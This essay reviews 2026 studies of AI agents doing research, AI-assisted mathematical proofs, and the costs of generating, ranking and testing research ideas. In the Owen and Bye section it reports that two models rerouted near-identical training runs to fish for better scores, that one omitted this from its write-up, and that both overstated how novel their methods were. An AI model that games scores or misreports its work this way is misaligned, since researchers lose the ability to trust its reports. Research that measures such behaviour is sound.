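Two 2026 studies had agents do the experiments as well as propose the ideas. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 with general-purpose tools, had six days per question. The researchers who wrote the original submissions then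 reviewed its papers.

They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had handled all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. Its starting hypotheses also resembled the authors' own early approaches. But it dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. In the persona project, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other, it tried a few signals from inside the model, and when those failed, it concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

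A good idea can easily fail a small test. Suppose a new method raises accuracy from 60% to 65%, and an agent tries the old and new methods on separate sets of 50 questions. The new method will score no higher than the old one about a third of the time. With 1,000 questions per method, this would happen only about 1% of the time.

The agent's own automated reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, but it needed to start again with a better design.

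The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The study also covered only two questions. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different tools had nearly all the same problems, so those problems were not specific to one model.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a narrower task set by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

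On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training considerably, and accounting for the slowdown reduces the figure to 15%. The improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, according to Owen and Bye.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's write-up did not mention them. Both models also presented their methods as newer than they were. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, and their agent readily dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The difference may come from the models or from the task, since Epoch AI's agents had a score to beat.

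SDPO is a demanding standard because it is one success chosen after the fact from everything human researchers tried. Nobody tested whether a human team with the same computing time and no internet access would find something as good. But coming up with the idea was not the agents' only difficulty. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 fell short of SDPO's score even though their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and Fable 5 fell short even with the paper's full text.

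Models can speed up AI research a great deal even before they can run an open-ended project alone. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a November assessment by the evaluation group METR. METR estimated that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's contribution to research.

### Problems that a proof can settle

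In mathematics and the theory of algorithms, a correct proof settles whether an idea works, and here models have done far better.

One example is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which goes back to a 2008 lecture. It concerns a polynomial p of degree d that takes a string of bits and always gives a value between 0 and 1. The influence of bit i is the average, over all strings X, of

(p(X) − p(Xⁱ))²

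where Xⁱ is X with bit i flipped. The conjecture is that if p varies enough, some bit must have a substantial influence, however long the string is. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, proves that if the variance of p is at least ε, some bit has an influence of at least (ε/d)⁷.

This matters for quantum computing because the probability that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind, with a degree at most twice the number of times the algorithm reads its input. An ordinary algorithm can read the most influential bit, fix its value, and repeat. On most inputs, it can therefore approximate the quantum algorithm's answer with only polynomially more reads. Larger quantum speedups need inputs with special structure.

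David Turturean, of the company Physical Superintelligence, chose and defined the problem, then built and ran the system. In it, many copies of a non-public Anthropic model searched the literature, proposed and tested ideas, and supervised one another. They began with known results, including an inequality by David Reimer, and looked for a version for "fractional certificates", which spread weights over the input bits to show which ones could change a function's value. On the third day they produced the first complete proof, with an exponent of 22, which they later lowered to 11 and then to 7. Each proof was confirmed in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A model drafted the paper, and Turturean reviewed and edited it.

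Four computer scientists then reorganised the proof into four main steps and connected them to earlier work, with some help from public models (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*). Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*) built a shorter proof on their own framework and needed only a special case of one of Turturean's inequalities. Other people were able to reuse part of the argument quickly, which is good evidence that it contains a real idea and not just a long calculation.

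Another example is an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026), gives a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Finding such a method had been an open problem for decades. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers verified, simplified and clarified the work.

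Models can also change the approach to a problem. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to show that four colours are not enough to colour a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. When OpenAI showed that five are not enough either, Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, expected the proof to come from a search for a larger network. Instead, the proof shows that any valid colouring with five colours would lead to a special "weak measurable" one, and that no such colouring exists. Measurable colourings were already known, but using weak ones to rule out every colouring was new.

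### Why neither result settles how good the rankings are

These successes don't validate tournament rankings, because proofs or computer checks, rather than tournaments, separated the good attempts from the bad. People had also already posed the problems and considered them important. A system can produce thousands of poor ideas and still succeed if a reliable check rejects them. When an ideation agent relies on a model judge instead, a plausible but mistaken idea can win.

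Researchers could use mathematics to test the rankings directly. Turturean's timeline records when the models first proposed each main statement and when they first proved it. The inequality they proposed first was not among the first they proved. A record that also included the abandoned approaches would let judges compare early ideas before seeing which ones led to a proof. If the judges favoured the ideas that later worked, that would be evidence for their rankings, at least in mathematics.

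The failures in open-ended research don't show that models lack ideas. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agent began with hypotheses like those of the human authors, and one of its papers received 3 out of 4 for originality, its highest mark on any criterion. Poor tests and a reluctance to change course then caused much of the failure. Kirgis and colleagues also count uncreative responses to setbacks among the causes, so a shortage of ideas may have contributed later on. The execution study avoids these failures of execution by having people run the experiments. In that study, the generated ideas lost their early lead but did not fall measurably behind the human ones.

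## What it costs to generate, rank and test an idea

The Chain-of-Ideas agent's figure of 50 cents covers one idea and its experiment design, revised once, at 2024 prices for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Li and colleagues call this a minimum in the preprint of *Chain of Ideas*, but not in the published version. Neither version's main text breaks the figure down, so it is unclear whether the 50 cents includes all three branches, or the extra drafts the agent writes when an idea fails the novelty check.

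### Tokens and prices

Companies charge for language models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Comparing agents by token count avoids depending on one year's prices. Chen and colleagues report how many tokens each system in Ideation Arena used per idea. The table covers the systems that ran on DeepSeek V3.2, at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens.

| System | Tokens per idea | Cost at $1 per million | Rank among 24 systems |
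|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 alone | 14,860 | 1.5 cents | 7 |
| SciMON | 32,595 | 3.3 cents | 18 |
| Virtual Scientists | 48,532 | 4.9 cents | 15 |
| AI-Researcher (Tang et al.) | 99,068 | 9.9 cents | 2 |
| MOOSE-Chem | 104,535 | 10.5 cents | 22 |
| ResearchAgent | 119,009 | 11.9 cents | 17 |

The cost depends on how many of the tokens are output, because output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, but Chen and colleagues give only the total number of tokens. The counts also exclude literature searches, so an agent in normal use would probably need more tokens.

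Using more tokens did not reliably produce better ideas. AI-Researcher used almost seven times as many as DeepSeek V3.2 alone and ranked five places higher, while ResearchAgent used eight times as many and ranked ten places lower. GPT-5.1 came first without an agent, using only 23,377 tokens. With the tokens AI-Researcher used for one idea, DeepSeek V3.2 alone could have written six. The best of those six might have been as good, but someone would have had to pick it out, and Ideation Arena did not include that comparison.

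*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of tokens for a given level of benchmark performance may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest of these rates, an idea that cost 50 cents in 2024 would cost half a cent in 2026.

Such rates are only a loose guide to the cost of ideas, because ideas, unlike benchmark questions, have no answer key for checking whether a cheaper model does as well as an expensive one. The rate also depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.23-fold on AIME 2024, a competition exam.

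Ideation Arena offers some direct evidence that good ideas now take fewer tokens to generate. Experts rated DeepSeek V3.2 alone 128 points above the older GPT-4o running inside AI-Researcher, though DeepSeek used only a fifth of the tokens. That gap implies that DeepSeek's ideas would win about 68% of the time. The reduction may be much smaller for someone who mainly wants an interesting subject, since Gu and Krenn found little improvement in how interesting the ideas were between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

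### Paying for the same idea twice

A price per idea is misleading if many of the ideas are duplicates. If each idea costs c and a share u of them are distinct, each distinct idea costs c/u. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, only about 200 (5%) of the 4,000 seed ideas on each topic were distinct. At 50 cents each, the 4,000 ideas would have cost $2,000, or $10 per distinct idea.

Si and colleagues paid far less than that because their agent removed duplicates before expanding the short seeds into full proposals. Suppose a seed costs 1 cent, expanding it costs 50 cents, and it takes 20 seeds to get a distinct one. Each distinct proposal then costs 70 cents, compared with $10.20 if all 20 seeds were expanded.

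The average also doesn't show that the cost of each new distinct idea rises as more ideas are generated. The share of new ideas fell with every batch, and the total number of distinct ideas eventually levelled off, even though the prompt listed the titles of all earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them. If each idea cost 50 cents and only one in 100 further ideas were new, the next distinct one would cost $50.

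The count of 200 distinct ideas may be too high. Si and colleagues treated two ideas as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was above 0.8, a threshold they chose by reading examples. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" scored 0.77, so they counted as distinct. Both use superposition as a metaphor for having a model consider several answers at once and estimate its uncertainty from them, so a researcher would probably not want to pay to test both.

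### Why more agents may not help

An obvious remedy is to have several agents with different roles discuss the topic. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, with more than 10,000 proposals on 20 topics. In each session, a group of agents discussed the topic and produced one proposal. The researchers ran 50 separate sessions per topic for each way of organising the group, mostly with DeepSeek-V3.

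Their main measure is the Vendi score, which estimates how many different ideas a set effectively contains. It starts from a table K of the similarities between all n proposals, where 1 means identical. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is:

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score measures how varied a set of proposals is. For fifty proposals, it ranges from 1 if all are identical to 50 if they have nothing in common. When five experts judged which of two sets was more varied, the score matched their judgments 87% of the time.

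Groups of agents playing early-career researchers scored highest for variety, at 8.08, and groups playing experts from different fields scored lowest, at 4.65. Groups in which a senior expert led junior researchers also produced very similar proposals. Chen, Tong and colleagues suggest that agents defer to authority and settle on safe generalities. Seniority alone doesn't explain the result, because when agents talked as equals, those playing senior researchers produced more varied ideas than those playing junior researchers.

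The expert groups scored higher for overall quality, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88. But DeepSeek-V3 both judged the proposals and wrote most of them, so this is weak evidence that the expert groups' ideas were better. The junior groups' proposals scored highest on workability.

Larger groups of agents added little variety for the extra computation. Chen, Tong and colleagues divide the Vendi score, which measures variety, by the number of agents and report that this ratio fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven. The total scores were therefore about 3.1 and 3.3, so four more agents increased variety by only about 6%. If every agent reads the whole discussion before each turn, the amount of reading grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, so seven agents would read about 5.4 times as much as three.

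Two changes to the discussion reduced repetition:

- **Writing before talking.** Each agent writes down its ideas before it sees anyone else's. This produced the most variety at the start of the discussion.
- **Splitting into subgroups.** Agents talk in small groups for part of the session. Variety recovered midway through, and the agents kept criticising one another's ideas for longer.

GPT-5.1's proposals stayed within a narrow range however the agents were organised. With o1-mini, a reasoning model, splitting the agents into subgroups seemed to reduce variety, although the agents' roles also differed in that comparison. Variety isn't valuable in itself, since a set of unrelated bad ideas would get a high Vendi score.

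A more useful measure would be the cost per idea that is both good and distinct. *IDEAgent*, which describes an agent released in July 2026, proposes a suitable count called Yield, the size of the largest set of ideas that all pass a quality threshold and differ from one another. Across 32 computer science topics, the agent's Yield was 3.89 times that of the best competing system. It also found at least one such idea on eight times as many topics, so the competitor succeeded on no more than four of the 32. A system can therefore produce many proposals cheaply and still have none that pass the threshold on most topics.

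### The cost of ranking

Choosing among n ideas with a round-robin takes (n − 1)/2 comparisons per idea, a number that grows as ideas are added.

Comparing two proposals as long as those from Si and colleagues' agent takes roughly 4,000 tokens, including instructions and a short reply. At $1 per million tokens, each comparison costs 0.4 cents. Comparing every pair among 200 ideas would then cost about $80, while running the five-round Swiss tournament that Si and colleagues used on the same ideas would cost about $2.

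The 2,800 model judgments in Idea Arena would cost about $11 at the same price. That averages seven judgments, or 28,000 tokens, for each of the 400 ideas. DeepSeek V3.2 used just over half as many tokens to write an idea in Ideation Arena, so ranking can cost more than generation even when a model does both.

Ranking ideas with experts is far more expensive than ranking them with a model. Li and colleagues do not say how long their ten experts took to compare 1,400 pairs of ideas, but at ten minutes a pair it would be 233 hours. Si and colleagues paid reviewers $25 for a review that took 32 minutes on average, or about $47 an hour. At that rate, having experts do the Idea Arena comparisons would cost about $11,000, a thousand times as much as using the model. Generating the 350 ideas would have cost $175 at 50 cents each.

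This difference explains much of the appeal of model judges. But a cheap ranking saves little money if the judge prefers the wrong ideas, because testing those ideas costs much more than ranking them.

### The cost of testing

In the execution study, Si and colleagues paid researchers $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing. The average project took 103 hours, so testing one idea cost about $2,660, not counting reimbursed computing costs. Reviewers received $50 for each of 181 reviews, adding about $210 per project. Together, the 43 finished projects cost roughly $123,000.

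This is a low estimate for research in general. Many experienced researchers would charge more than $20 an hour, and the participants had another incentive, the chance to develop the projects into their own papers. At $50 an hour, the same work would cost $5,750 per idea. The ideas also involved only prompting, and a study in biology or medicine could cost many times more.

### Adding it up

A realistic project would generate many ideas and test only a few. Suppose a laboratory wants 100 distinct ideas, has experts review them all, and tests the best five. The table uses the illustrative price of $10 per distinct idea and the rates that Si and colleagues paid. Their 298 reviews of untested proposals covered 130 different ideas and cost about $57 per idea.

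| Step | Calculation | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate the ideas | 100 × $10 | $1,000 | 5% |
| Review the proposals | 100 × $57 | $5,700 | 27% |
| Test the best five | 5 × $2,660 | $13,300 | 63% |
| Review the results | 5 × $210 | $1,050 | 5% |
| Total | | $21,050 | 100% |

Judging and testing make up 95% of the total cost, even with a generous allowance for duplicates. If every idea were distinct and cost 50 cents, generation would make up 0.2%. Further falls in token prices would therefore save this laboratory almost nothing, unless models also took over the judging or the testing.

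Replacing the expert reviews of the proposals with a model tournament would cut the total to about $15,350. To justify their cost, the experts would have to choose ideas that succeed in testing about 37% more often than the tournament's choices, for example almost 14% of the time rather than 10%. The execution study gives little reason to expect this, because reviewers' overall scores before testing had almost no correlation with their scores afterwards. The $5,700 could instead pay for testing two more ideas.

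Having agents run the experiments would save researchers' time but might not make testing cheap. At an illustrative $2 an hour, the 3,000 GPU-hours that Epoch AI gave each model would cost $6,000, more than twice what Si and colleagues paid a person to carry out an idea. In mathematics, by contrast, checking a formal proof costs little, so it makes sense to generate many attempts.
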